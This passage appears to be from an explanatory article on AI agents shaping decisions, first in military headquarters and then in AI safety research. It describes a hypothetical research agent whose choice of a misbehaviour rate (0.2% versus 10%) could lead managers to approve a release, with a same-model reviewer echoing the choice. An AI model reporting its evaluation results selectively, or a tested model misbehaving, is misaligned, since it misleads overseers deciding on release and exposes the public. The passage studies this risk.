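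A system that helps to sort information isn't choosing a strategy, but it can influence a commander's choice without recommending anything, much as the agent's choice of a yield measure influenced the analysts. An exercise can show whether a headquarters decides faster, but it is much weaker evidence that the decisions are better, because its designers also decide how the enemy responds. Staffs from different countries that rely on the same system would also share its errors, so their agreement would be less reassuring than it seemed.

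Agents such as OpenAI's automated research intern already do some of the research in AI laboratories. Herdağdelen and colleagues are concerned that agents' leanings could determine decisions in AI safety research, and 凤凰网 reports their warning that many teams using the same model could produce a false consensus.

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 tests on a new model, but only 20 give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and it does so in two of them. The rate of misbehaviour is 0.2% of all tests, or 10% of the tests that offered an opportunity. An analyst could defend either figure, and a manager who sees only the first may approve a release that the second would have delayed. If a reviewer checks the report with the same model that runs the agent, it may well choose the same measure, and the laboratory might not learn which figure was the better guide until the public is using the product.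 The laboratory can reduce this risk with little effort by having people choose the measure before the agent runs the tests.
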